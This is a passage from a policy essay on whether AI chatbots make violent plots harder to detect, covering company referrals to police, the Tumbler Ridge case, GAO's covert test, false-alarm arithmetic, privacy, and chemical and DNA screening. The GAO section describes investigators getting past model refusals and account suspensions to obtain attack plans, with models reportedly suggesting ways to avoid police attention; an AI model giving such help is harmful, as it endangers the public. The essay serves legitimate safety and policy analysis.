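The chances of success at each step multiply, as they do at the stages of a plot. Suppose that the software flags 90 percent of plotters, reviewers escalate half of those, the company refers half of the escalated cases, and the police stop half of the people referred to them. This process would then catch about 11 percent of plotters who use the model. Perfect software would raise the figure to only 12.5 percent, while referring every escalated case would raise it to 22.5 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why the referral decision deserves at least as much attention as the detection software.

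The word "imminent" doesn't fit the early stages of a plot well, because a man who is still choosing a weapon may be months from an attack, if he ever gets there. OpenAI adds that its criteria are flexible and that a user doesn't have to mention a target, a method and a time, but the staff still need some sign that he means to hurt someone. If Tobias asks only technical questions, the model may refuse him and the staff may ban him, but they will have little reason to think an attack is near. They will have much more reason if he tells the chatbot what he told his brother.

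An AI company is probably best at noticing leakage, in which plotters hint at or reveal their intentions. Plotters did this before AI, and they still do it in front of friends and relatives. The company is less likely to report technical questions asked without such hints, which are the questions plotters are supposed to now ask AI instead of other people, unless a question is so specific to weapons that it has almost no innocent explanation.

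Banning a user can also make him harder to track, because he learns that someone has noticed him and can take his questions elsewhere, where the company can't see them. Police often let a plot run while they gather evidence. An AI company could in theory do the same by leaving an account open at the police's request, but it would then be serving a suspected attacker, and OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately.

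### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known failure of this process involved a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of a young resident who had been describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. The company decided the conversations did not indicate a credible and imminent risk. It banned the account but did not refer it to the police.

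On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people, most of them at the town's secondary school, and then committed suicide. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. It later found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

Software flagged the danger about eight months before the attack, and human reviewers took it seriously enough to argue about it. The process failed at the fourth step. It also failed to a lesser degree at the third, because the ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT.

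It is harder to say whether a referral would have saved anyone. The police had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. The extra information in a report from OpenAI might have made them act, but an officer might equally have visited again, found nothing that justified an arrest and left. Strom and colleagues found that some American plots went ahead after the authorities had received a clue.

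After the shooting, OpenAI changed its criteria and told the Canadian government that the new ones were more flexible and would have led it to refer the June 2025 account. The April 2026 policy contains the looser wording. The change makes sense for a case like this one, but the right account was easy to pick out in February 2026 because everybody knew what its owner had done. In June 2025, the reviewers presumably had many other accounts that described gun violence, and most of those users have not shot anyone.

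NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that families of the victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit in the deaths and injuries. If a court held OpenAI liable, every AI company would have a strong reason to report more.

The case is a poor example of AI making plots harder to detect, since the attack required no difficult technical step and nobody has identified an expert or accomplice whom ChatGPT replaced. It may be an example of the opposite effect, because the attacker wrote down violent thoughts where a company could read them, while a private notebook would not have alerted anyone.

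### What the companies disclose

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said in a post called "Community safety report and new protections for teens" that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the post doesn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to an arrest, or how many there had been in earlier quarters.

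OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February. That is roughly one referral in the quarter for every 4.5 million weekly users. Nobody can tell from this rate whether the company reports too little or too much, because the number of those users who were planning an attack is unknown.

OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence that referrals work. One is about cyberstalking in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The discussions lasted two months. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer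 denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's questions without ChatGPT's replies.

Both stories are useful examples of a company noticing threats. But neither involves a person who wanted to build a weapon and needed to learn how, so they aren't evidence that the company notices the early stages of a weapons plot. The Brazilian case also falls outside the quarter in question, because someone who left custody on 13 August after 54 days must have been detained around 20 June.

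The October post also announced new limits on ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the model will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their equipment, even where other websites have the same information. It will also answer more cautiously if a user's recent chats contain warning signs. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) adds that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a chat early denies the user help, but it also stops a conversation that might have convinced a reviewer to call the police.

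OpenAI has promised a public report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the figures most relevant here, such as how many accounts its software flags, how many its staff escalate, and what the police find when they follow up a referral.

Referrals differ from government requests, in which the authorities ask the company for user data. OpenAI publishes counts of these requests. OpenAI (2026) commits to handing over user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

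| Type of request | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name, email address and payments | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the requests for account details, 62 of the requests for content and one of the ten emergency requests. The table excludes American national security requests, which the law allows the company to report only as a range. For that half-year, the range was 0 to 249.

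Requests more than doubled in six months, from 309 to 794, which suggests that investigators increasingly see ChatGPT as a source of evidence. But an investigator usually has to suspect someone before requesting their conversations. The requests cover all kinds of crime, and in a terrorism case they would mostly produce evidence about a plot that investigators had already learned of in another way.

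In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and software can recognise many of the images by comparing them with a list of known ones. No such list exists for plots, and a reviewer who reads a violent conversation has to guess what a stranger will do next, which is much less certain than judging whether an image is illegal.

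Other companies disclose less relevant information. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes periodic reports on misuse. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions one from September, in which Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. This case is closer to the subject than either of OpenAI's examples, because the users wanted technical help with a weapon and the company noticed. But a few selected cases can't show what share of such users Anthropic notices. Google publishes counts of government requests across all its services, without showing how many concerned its Gemini models, and its reports on Gemini misuse deal largely with state-backed hackers.

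### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, got attack plans from four chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO reported the test in *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026.

GAO chose two scenarios, a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. In April 2026 it randomly assigned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, two to each scenario, and ran one test on each platform without the companies' knowledge. All four platforms produced plans that included locations and methods, each in under 12 hours. Both grid plans targeted substations, one with a drone and the other with firearms.

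The investigators then checked the plans by doing research, visiting the sites and interviewing experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. They judged the plans viable, although Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports some mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have blocked the view of the target.

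According to GAO, the information was not new, but the platforms turned it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Planning that fast would leave relatives and informants much less time to notice a plot in its early stages.

ABC News reports that both platforms in the bomb scenario suggested ways to avoid police attention. GovAI describes two ways a plot could become harder to detect, and this is the first. GAO has kept its prompts secret, so it isn't clear whether the investigators asked for this advice or the models volunteered it. If the models volunteered it, developers can't rely on suspicious requests to alert them to a plot.

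GAO's prompts set off safeguards on every platform at some point. These included refusals, removal of information and suspended accounts, and GAO's investigators got round them with well-known techniques. A suspension means that some system at the company detected the misuse. GAO's summary doesn't specify which company suspended an account or whether a person reviewed it, and neither the summary nor the press coverage mentions a referral to the police. These omissions are weak evidence that the companies missed the tests, because each plan took less than 12 hours and a human reviewer might not have reached the account by then.

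The reviewer's job would probably have been hard, because a company that grades answers one at a time can miss an attack plan that emerges over a whole conversation. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh describes discussing more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. Its representatives said that the model had given harmless answers to a third of them, refused another third, and steered towards something less harmful on the rest. Walsh replied that GAO had still got what it was after.

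On the other hand, a hundred refusals in a few hours is a striking pattern, and a lecturer or a search engine would never accumulate such a record. Ordinary users mostly give up after a refusal or rephrase once or twice. Software that counted refusals on dangerous subjects might flag a persistent plotter even if it couldn't assess any single answer. It would also flag researchers, journalists, and teenagers testing the limits for fun.

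Not all the companies accepted the findings. Anthropic conceded that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but wrote that it could not verify GAO's results and objected to the comparison between models. Google answered that GAO had tested earlier versions. One test per platform is too few to rank them, but it is enough to show that all four could fail, and the companies' replies do not refute that.

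GAO tested whether the platforms would help. Testing how well the companies spot and respond to misuse would require different measurements, such as when each company flagged the account and what its staff did about it. In March 2026, members of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) asked GAO to examine how federal agencies work with technology companies to detect extremists' use of AI. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans hearings on AI risks in January.

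### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service has 1 billion users, 1,000 of whom are plotting an attack. Its software flags 90 percent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1 percent of the people it flags are plotters.

The software in this example is very good, which is necessary because innocent users outnumber plotters by a million to one. Changing one assumption at a time shows what would help. The last row adds human reviewers to the original case.

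| Assumptions | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Software flags every plotter | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.0% |
| Only 100 users are plotting | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.001 percent | 900 | 10,000 | 8.3% |
| Reviewers dismiss 99 percent of false flags and 10 percent of real ones | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |

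Cutting the error rate among innocent users changes the proportion far more than catching the last hundred plotters, which barely affects it. Good reviewers help most, but the police would still receive more wrong names than right ones, and either the software or the staff would miss 190 of the 1,000 plotters.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a reviewer spends fifteen minutes on each flag in the original case, the reviews would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for fourteen people, which a large AI company can easily afford. If the company instead sent every flag to the police, and each took an officer one working day, the police would need around 450 officers for a year and would be investigating 100,000 innocent people.

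Police already work with poor leads. Going by Mueller and Stewart's estimate for the FBI's terrorism leads, even unreviewed flags from this imaginary service would be useful far more often. That doesn't mean police would want another 100,000 leads.

The assumption about reviewers is the weakest in the table, because they read the same words the software did. A novelist, a frightened student and a plotter may all ask how past attackers prepared, and OpenAI acknowledges that people bring up violence for fictional, historical and political reasons. Walsh thinks current AI can't work out the motive behind a question. A human reader often can't either from the text alone. The lecturer at least knows that Tobias is not one of her students, and his brother knows whether he tends to joke about bombs. An AI company can't ring the brother, but the police can, so some doubtful cases will be resolved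 only if the company refers them to the police.

The 90 percent figure is also optimistic. It might be realistic for people who describe an attack they want to commit. It would be much lower for people who ask ordinary-sounding technical questions, unless the software flagged so many chemistry students that reviewers couldn't keep up with the false alarms.

### Privacy and the duty to warn

People who want more reporting from AI companies compare the companies to therapists. In 1969 a student in California told a psychologist at his university's health service that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to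 another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking confidentiality.

The reasoning partly applies to AI companies. If an employee has read a user's plan to kill a particular person, it is hard to see why the user's privacy should outweigh the victim's life. Banning the user protects the company's product more than it protects the victim. The user also has a weaker claim to secrecy than a patient, since no professional promised him confidentiality.

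But a therapist has met the patient, often many times, and can ask another question before deciding. The company's reviewer has a transcript from a stranger, who may live in a country she knows nothing about. The Tarasoff case also involved a named victim, while plotters in the early stages may not have chosen a target. A duty limited to threats against identifiable people would cover the Brazilian farmer but not Tobias. Extending it to Tobias would mean applying it to suspicious curiosity, which would produce many more false alarms.

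A legal duty to report would lead companies to send the police anything doubtful if courts punished them for failing to report an attacker but never for reporting an innocent person. If the duty applied only to what employees actually knew, companies could escape it by reading fewer messages. American law on child abuse material has this weakness, because it requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it. Legislators can't simply order companies to search, either. A company that scans messages on its own initiative is a private party, but if it scans them on the government's instructions, American courts may treat it as a government agent and apply the constitutional limits on police searches.

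The privacy objection is strongest for people who are not dangerous. Many people have violent thoughts that alarm them, and some will tell a chatbot before they tell a doctor. If they believe that a stranger may read the conversation and call the police, they may tell nobody. That would be a loss in itself, and it could increase violence if talking would have led some of them to calm down or seek help. Nobody knows how often this happens. The harm to people whom a company reports by mistake is easier to see. The farmer in Espírito Santo spent 54 days in custody based on conversations that his lawyer calls incomplete, and it is unclear whether he meant what he wrote.

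Stronger privacy protections could also prevent AI companies from seeing conversations at all. In a post about its legal dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI said that its long-term plans include client-side encryption, which would make conversations with ChatGPT inaccessible even to the company. Software on the user's device might still check messages before encrypting them and pass on only the most alarming ones. Without such checks, a hosted model would give a plotter nearly as much secrecy as a model on his own computer, and it would give him better answers.

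A reasonable compromise is to let software scan widely, have people read only a small number of flagged accounts, and refer a case when there are signs of both intent and ability to act, even if the attack doesn't seem close. Not requiring imminence matters more for weapons plots than for shootings, because weapons plots take longer to prepare. The company should also send the whole conversation, including the model's replies, so that the police can judge whether the user was planning something or playing along with a story. This approach still requires accepting some false alarms. A false alarm that leads to eight weeks in a cell does much more damage than one that leads to a short, polite visit, so the right threshold depends partly on how the police in a given country behave.

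### Models that leave no company record

This applies only to hosted models. The developer of an open-weight model knows that many people have downloaded it but can't see what they ask it. Police may find the conversations if they later seize the computer, but only after something else has led them to the suspect.

The user can also remove the model's safeguards or download a version from which someone else has removed them, which affects how much technical help the model gives. The missing record would matter for detection even if the safeguards worked perfectly, because a refusal on a home computer alerts nobody. GAO's testers set off alarms at all four companies, but a plotter who met the same refusals on his own machine could keep trying indefinitely.

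The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by months. This lag gives some protection, because when a hosted model first becomes able to help with a task, anyone who wants that help has to go through a company until an open-weight model catches up. For the hardest tasks, such as solving problems in advanced laboratory work, companies and governments have a chance during those months to see how people try to misuse the new ability.

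The lag between open-weight models and the best models does almost nothing to keep planning help from plotters, because models could do the work some time ago. Boko Haram's fighters were using AI to plan attacks in 2024. The plans that alarmed GAO came from models available in the spring of 2026, and open-weight models have had more than half a year since then to catch up. A plotter doesn't need the best model to explain a manual, compare targets or suggest why a simple device failed. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, which tested mostly open-weight models, found many answers that went beyond a web search.

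Even for hard tasks, the protection covers only what hosted models have learned to do in the last few months. OpenAI's o3, which did so well against virologists, came out in April 2025. If open-weight models are only months behind in biology as well, the best of them have probably passed o3's level. The main remaining protection against a biological attack is the need for practical skill and materials that no model can provide.

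Hardware limits make plotters a little easier to observe. The largest open-weight models don't fit on a home computer, so a plotter has to either use a smaller model that gives worse answers or run a large one on someone else's machines. If he pays a company to run the model, the conversations are on a server again, and there is a customer account and a payment. But that company may be a small business that rents out computing power and has no team of reviewers, and it may promise its customers that it keeps no logs. The conversations are of little use to the police if the only company able to read them has chosen not to.

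Stricter monitoring of the large services will therefore catch some plotters and drive others away. The ones who stay will tend to be impulsive, careless or looking for company, like many of the attackers who have turned up in ChatGPT's records so far. Those who leave will tend to be patient and to think about getting caught before they start. They are also the most likely to get a difficult weapon to work, so a company could refer more people to the police every year while a shrinking share of the most dangerous plotters used its service. The break-even rate, at which detection through chats makes up for the contacts that AI replaces, would then be higher than a simple count of plotters suggests.

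## What AI help leaves visible

Even if Tobias asks an open-weight model all his questions at home, his threats, purchases and work on the weapon can still give him away. These clues can make up for the lost ones only if people notice and report them and AI doesn't weaken them too.

### What plotters tell other people

Most people who plot alone give something away. Gill, Horgan and Deckert, in *Bombing Alone*, published in 2014, looked at 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist attacks alone or nearly alone. Rose and Morrison (2021), in *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists*, cite the main results, which suggest that relatives and friends often knew what was coming. Later studies found less disclosure of actual plans. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, examined 55 cases in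 greater detail, and the FBI published a study of 52 American attackers in 2019, which WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019) summarises. British police files on 49 plotters supplied the data for Gill, Corner and colleagues, in *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*

| Study | General warning signs | Knowledge of the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert (119 people) | Others knew of extremist views: 79% | Family and friends knew of the intent: 64%. Others knew details of the preparation: 58% |
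| Schuurman and colleagues (55 people) | Told others of extremist views: 86% | Spoke of an unspecified attack: about a third. Revealed a specific intention: 26% |
| FBI (52 people) | Bystanders had voiced concern: 100% | Someone knew of research, planning or preparation: 25% |
| British police files (49 people) | Said they wanted to hurt others: 73% | A bystander witnessed planning or preparation: 63% |

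The FBI's figure for how often other people knew of the plot is low partly because everyone in its sample went on to attack. The sample would leave out a plotter whose sister called the police in time. The other three samples include people who never attacked.

Schuurman and colleagues' sample has the opposite problem. They took 43 of their 55 cases from Gill, Horgan and Deckert's list, choosing the ones with the most information about preparation, and a plotter who talks tends to leave more information. Even so, they found that the plotter revealed a specific intention in only 26 percent of cases. The two studies may differ because of what they counted, since a relative can work out what someone is planning without being told. Depending on the definition, someone outside the plot knew something of the plan in roughly a quarter to two thirds of these cases.

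The talk also tends to start early. In Schuurman and colleagues' rough timeline, plotters began to voice their convictions and then their intentions months or years before the attack, and did most of their practical preparation after that. Leakage is therefore an early clue that does not depend on where the plotter gets his technical answers.

These percentages measure what people knew, which is very different from how often they called the police. In all of the FBI's cases, bystanders had expressed concern about the attacker's behaviour at some point, and the attack still happened. The FBI's director wrote in the report that bystanders need help to overcome a "natural resistance to reporting". Among Schuurman and colleagues' plotters, 58 percent gave others the impression that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent, but only 27 percent were suspected of terrorism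 by the authorities while preparing. In many cases, what people noticed either never reached the authorities or did not worry them enough.

Rose and Morrison's data, drawn from court records on 31 people in the United States inspired by Islamic State, give some indication of what happens when leakage reaches the police. Two of the 26 people who leaked began their attack, compared with three of the five who did not. FBI agents or informants had been in contact with 22 of the 26 and with none of the five.

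The real difference is probably smaller than the reported one. Some of the leakage was to undercover agents, so the FBI was already involved. The sample also includes only people convicted in court, which leaves out attackers who died at the scene. But the results fit the idea that talking makes a plotter more likely to be caught.

### Whether a chatbot could replace a confidant

AI could still reduce leakage if plotters confided in a chatbot, as Jaswant Singh Chail did, instead of in a friend. Testing that would require comparing similar plotters with and without a chatbot to talk to, but so far there are only individual cases.

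Whether a chatbot would replace a disclosure depends partly on why the plotter talks. Rose and Morrison suggest that people who post threats in public may want to frighten others or become famous, and a chatbot gives them no audience. They suggest that plotters who talk to fellow sympathisers may be anxious about the details of the plan, and a chatbot could ease that anxiety quite well. Schuurman and colleagues add that lone plotters often want someone they regard as an authority to tell them that violence is legitimate. A chatbot would probably meet that need less well.

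Plotters who leak also tend to do it more than once. In Rose and Morrison's sample, 20 of the 26 told at least two kinds of people, such as fellow sympathisers and members of the public. If every disclosure to a sympathiser had gone to a chatbot instead, 22 of the 26 would still have leaked to someone else. The remaining leaks would probably have revealed less, though, because plotters mostly told sympathisers about their intentions and the details of their plans, while the public mostly heard general support for Islamic State.

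The British police files provide the best evidence that plotters can learn privately and still behave in ways that others notice. About 82 percent of the 49 plotters had learned something about carrying out an attack from online sources, and only 16 percent had received hands-on training. Yet 63 percent had a bystander to their planning or preparation, so at least 22 must have both learned online and had a bystander.

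Most of the bystanders had seen something worrying, such as a colleague looking at a bomb-making manual at work, rather than heard a confession. A chatbot might remove some of these signs, because a conversation on a phone is easier to overlook than a printed manual, and investigators found manuals at the homes or on the property of 71 percent of the plotters. But a chatbot would not hide changes in a plotter's behaviour. RUSI (2016), the British defence and security institute, found that 34 percent of the lone attackers and plotters in its study had changed their behaviour noticeably. This was true of 50 percent of religiously inspired terrorists but only 15 percent of right-wing ones, so relatives of right-wing terrorists may have fewer signs to notice.

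Isolated people would be the most likely to confide in a chatbot instead of a person, but fewer attackers may be isolated than the phrase "lone wolf" suggests. UPI (2019) reports that most of the attackers in the FBI's study had family, acquaintances or online contacts who could have noticed something.

### Buying chemicals

Someone who learns about a chemical from a chatbot still has to obtain it. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, covers chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also go into homemade explosives. It restricts the general public's access to the most dangerous products, though some countries allow purchases under licence, and it requires sellers to report suspicious transactions involving any of the listed chemicals.

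Reporting works in three steps:

1. The seller looks at the customer as well as the product. The rules tell staff to consider, among other things, whether the customer can plausibly explain what the purchase is for. For the restricted products, the seller also checks a business customer's identity and whether the stated use fits its trade.
2. If there are reasonable grounds to suspect that someone means to make explosives, the seller reports the transaction within 24 hours to a national contact point, which has to be available day and night. Online marketplaces have the same duty.
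3. The authorities decide whether to investigate. The seller may refuse the sale, but an attempted purchase still has to go into a report.

The duty to report attempted purchases matters because a man whom a shop turns away may still leave a record with the police. The seller also has a legal duty that the lecturer lacks, and trained shop assistants have been told what to look for and whom to call.

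Each member state must send the European Commission a yearly count of suspicious transactions, with online and offline reports listed separately. These counts can show whether sellers are reporting more, but not how many of the buyers were plotters. The regulation set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for evaluating how well the system works. In November 2025, the Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) described that evaluation as still under way, after a public consultation earlier in the year.

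The record before 2021 is a reason for caution. The Commission lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, Parsons Green and Lyon between 2015 and 2019. All happened under an earlier regulation that also called for reports of suspicious transactions. The EU tightened its controls because, according to the current regulation, the old ones had not adequately stopped criminals from getting the chemicals. The list of attacks doesn't show how many other plots the old rules exposed.

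The United States relies more on voluntary reporting by sellers and on security rules for particular industries. One of its main federal programmes, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), covered about 3,200 high-risk sites that made, stored or used dangerous chemicals. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023 and had not renewed it two years later. The lapse ended the government's power under the programme to inspect these sites, enforce their security plans and check staff against the terrorist watch list.

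CFATS was mainly a defence against theft and sabotage, although its standards also encouraged sites to know their customers. Its loss matters most when a plotter works at a chemical plant or plans to steal from one. For someone like Tobias, who would order from a supplier under his own name, the employee who reads the order is still the more important observer, as in the Aldawsari case.

### Ordering DNA

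Some biological work requires DNA that a specialist company makes to order. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call this step a critical control point because it turns a computer design into a physical molecule. AI can help with the design, but ordering the DNA still gives someone outside the plot a chance to examine the design and the customer.

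Companies can screen DNA orders in two ways. Sequence screening compares the ordered DNA with a database of sequences associated with dangerous organisms and toxins. Customer screening checks who is placing the order and whether they have a legitimate reason for it. Each check makes the other more useful, because a worrying sequence may be normal in an order from a vaccine laboratory, and a customer with no obvious laboratory may want something harmless. Chan and colleagues recommend combining the two, along with secure records and common definitions of which sequences are concerning. They also describe SecureDNA, a system that checks an order against a database of hazards without revealing the contents of either, which protects both customers' research and the list of hazards.

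Companies that screen orders can report a suspicious order as well as refuse it. Under American guidance, they should contact the FBI if they can't resolve their concerns about an order, which makes them observers like chemical suppliers.

The rules on screening are still developing. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing it. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and Chan and colleagues were still arguing for common standards in 2026. Screening also applies only to plots that need synthetic DNA, so it would not have affected the ricin cases, in which the plotters got their poison from plants.

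### Making and testing the weapon

Making a weapon leaves traces that no conversation with an AI system can remove. A neighbour may notice smells, noise or odd deliveries. A landlord may come in to fix a leak, and a plotter who hurts himself may need a hospital. In Schuurman and colleagues' sample, most plotters kept their weapons, explosives or ingredients at home. Only 24 percent tried to hide them, and only 11 percent acquired a remote place to prepare.

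Accidents can expose a plot. In January 1995, a fire in a Manila flat led police to a bomb workshop and to plans for blowing up airliners. But people can also misread an accident. On 16 August 2017, an explosion destroyed a house in Alcanar, Spain, where a jihadist cell was making bombs. The authorities did not realise in time that the explosion was connected to terrorism, and the next day a member of the cell drove a van into crowds in Barcelona.

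Hospitals face a similar difficulty, because injuries and poisonings usually have innocent explanations. Roger Bergendorff went to hospital in Las Vegas with breathing problems in February 2008, about two weeks before a relative found ricin in his motel room. The hospital visit alone did not expose him. (It is unclear whether he planned to use the ricin on anyone.)

AI might reduce the number of accidents, as the former Boko Haram fighter's remark about trial and error suggests. But a beginner who trusts a wrong answer may have an accident that a more cautious person would have avoided by giving up.

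### Whether suspicious orders would become rarer

Better planning could make purchases less conspicuous. Sellers often rely on the customer's explanation, and a plotter who understands what he is buying will probably sound more like an ordinary customer. He may also make fewer ordering mistakes. If this effect is large, AI weakens the later clues as well as the early ones, and suppliers can't be relied on to catch the people the lecturer missed.

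AI help could also lead to more plots that can be detected, because some people would never have tried without it. Schuurman and colleagues argue that most people can't stay motivated to attack unless they think they can succeed. A chatbot that makes a difficult weapon seem manageable could therefore keep more plotters going until they have to order something, which others could notice.

Experiments reviewed by Chan and colleagues suggest that many of these people would then get stuck. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modest progress on some steps. In a separate study of computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. If plotters are similar, AI will help them more with planning than with laboratory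 work, and they will fail at a stage when they are buying supplies and leaving physical evidence. However, the models in the laboratory study are well over a year old, and according to an analysis Chan and colleagues cite, such tests understate the danger.

The two effects could offset each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clumsy order has a 20 percent chance of leading to a report and good advice cuts this to 10 percent. A plotter who places one order has halved his risk. But if the same advice persuades him to keep trying after two failures, he places three orders, and his overall chance of being reported rises to about 27 percent. There is no good evidence on which effect is larger in practice. The answer probably varies with the weapon, since a plotter who repeatedly fails at a difficult step needs more supplies than one who succeeds the first time.

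### Detection at a later stage

If AI removes early contacts but leaves purchases and production visible, police will discover more of their cases late. Late discovery has an advantage, because many people say violent things or ask strange questions, but far fewer also try to get the means to act. Schuurman and colleagues treat the combination of intent and capability as a way to reduce false alarms. A supplier's report about an order may therefore give police a stronger reason to act than a lecturer's report about a letter.

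When the first sign of a plot comes later, police have less time and fewer chances to recover from a mistake. If they dismiss an odd letter, they may still hear about the same man when he places an order. But if they first hear of him through the order and dismiss that, they may get no further warning before an attack.

Late clues may also be weaker without an early one. A report about a purchase means more to an officer who already has a file on the buyer. For example, the public tip helped confirm suspicions about Sief Allah H. in Cologne. Strom and colleagues' cases also suggest this, since a stockpile was never the first clue.

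Schuurman and colleagues name Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, as one of the rare lone attackers who took secrecy seriously and were especially dangerous because of it. Even he left a trace when he bought supplies. Norwegian customs told the security service about one of his foreign purchases in December 2010, but the purchase did not look important enough by itself, and the service did not follow it up before the attack the next July.

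The weapon also affects how much police can rely on later clues. Guns were the most common choice in Schuurman and colleagues' sample, chosen by 62 percent of the plotters. Fewer than half of the guns had been bought specifically for an attack, so many of those plotters had no revealing purchase left to make. For them, leakage is often the main clue, and a chatbot confidant might reduce it. Bombs and chemical weapons leave more clues because the plotter usually has to gather ingredients and then spend time working with them.

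## How much the risk of attack would change

Four numbers, multiplied together, give the attacks to expect in a year:

Expected attacks = N × e × t × l

- N is the number of plots that people start.
- e is the chance that a plot passes through the early stages unnoticed.
- t is the chance that a plotter who gets that far produces a working weapon.
- l is the chance that a plot with a working weapon also passes through the later stages unnoticed.

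Each chance applies only to plots that have survived so far. The starting assumption is that police stop every plot that someone notices. All values below are illustrative unless they come from a source.

Researchers already model other AI risks this way. For a cyberattack, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts per year, their chance of completing each step and the damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses attempts, chance of success and harm for both cyber and biological risks. The closest precedent, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), separates success in the laboratory from "operational" success, which includes avoiding the police. But operational success is a single term for the whole plot, and the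 argument about private AI help needs separate terms for the early and later stages.

Suppose that people start 100 plots (N) and 60 percent pass the early stages unnoticed (e). A quarter of the remaining plotters produce a working weapon (t), and half of those escape notice until they attack (l). That gives 7.5 attacks. If private AI help raises e from 0.6 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, there are 10 attacks, or 33 percent more. Because N, t and l stay the same, the risk is multiplied by e'/e, the ratio of the new e to the old one.

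Since e' cannot exceed 1, this ratio cannot exceed 1/e, so hiding plotters in the early stages can multiply the risk by at most 1.67 in this example. The limit is lower where police catch few plotters early, because there is less early detection for AI to prevent. If outsiders discover 20 to 55 percent of plots early, as they seem to for known jihadist plots in the United States, e is between 0.8 and 0.45 and the limit is between 1.25 and 2.2 times the present risk. If AI also helps plotters stay hidden in the later stages, the limit rises to 1/(e × l), or 3.3 in the example.

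If t is zero, the risk of attack doesn't change, because the plotters whom AI hides all fail anyway. If t is very small, the risk rises by the same percentage as before, but the increase matters much less. With t at one in a thousand and 100 plots a year, the same change in e raises the expected number of attacks from 0.03 to 0.04 a year, which is one extra attack per century.

Technical help can raise the risk much more when a weapon is hard to make. Righetti estimates that about 1 percent of people with science degrees could make a virus in a laboratory. If AI added ten percentage points to that share and also helped with planning, the estimated chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent a year, nearly sevenfold. Early concealment alone could have as large an effect only if police now catch about 85 percent of such plotters in the early stages.

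### How contacts and time determine e

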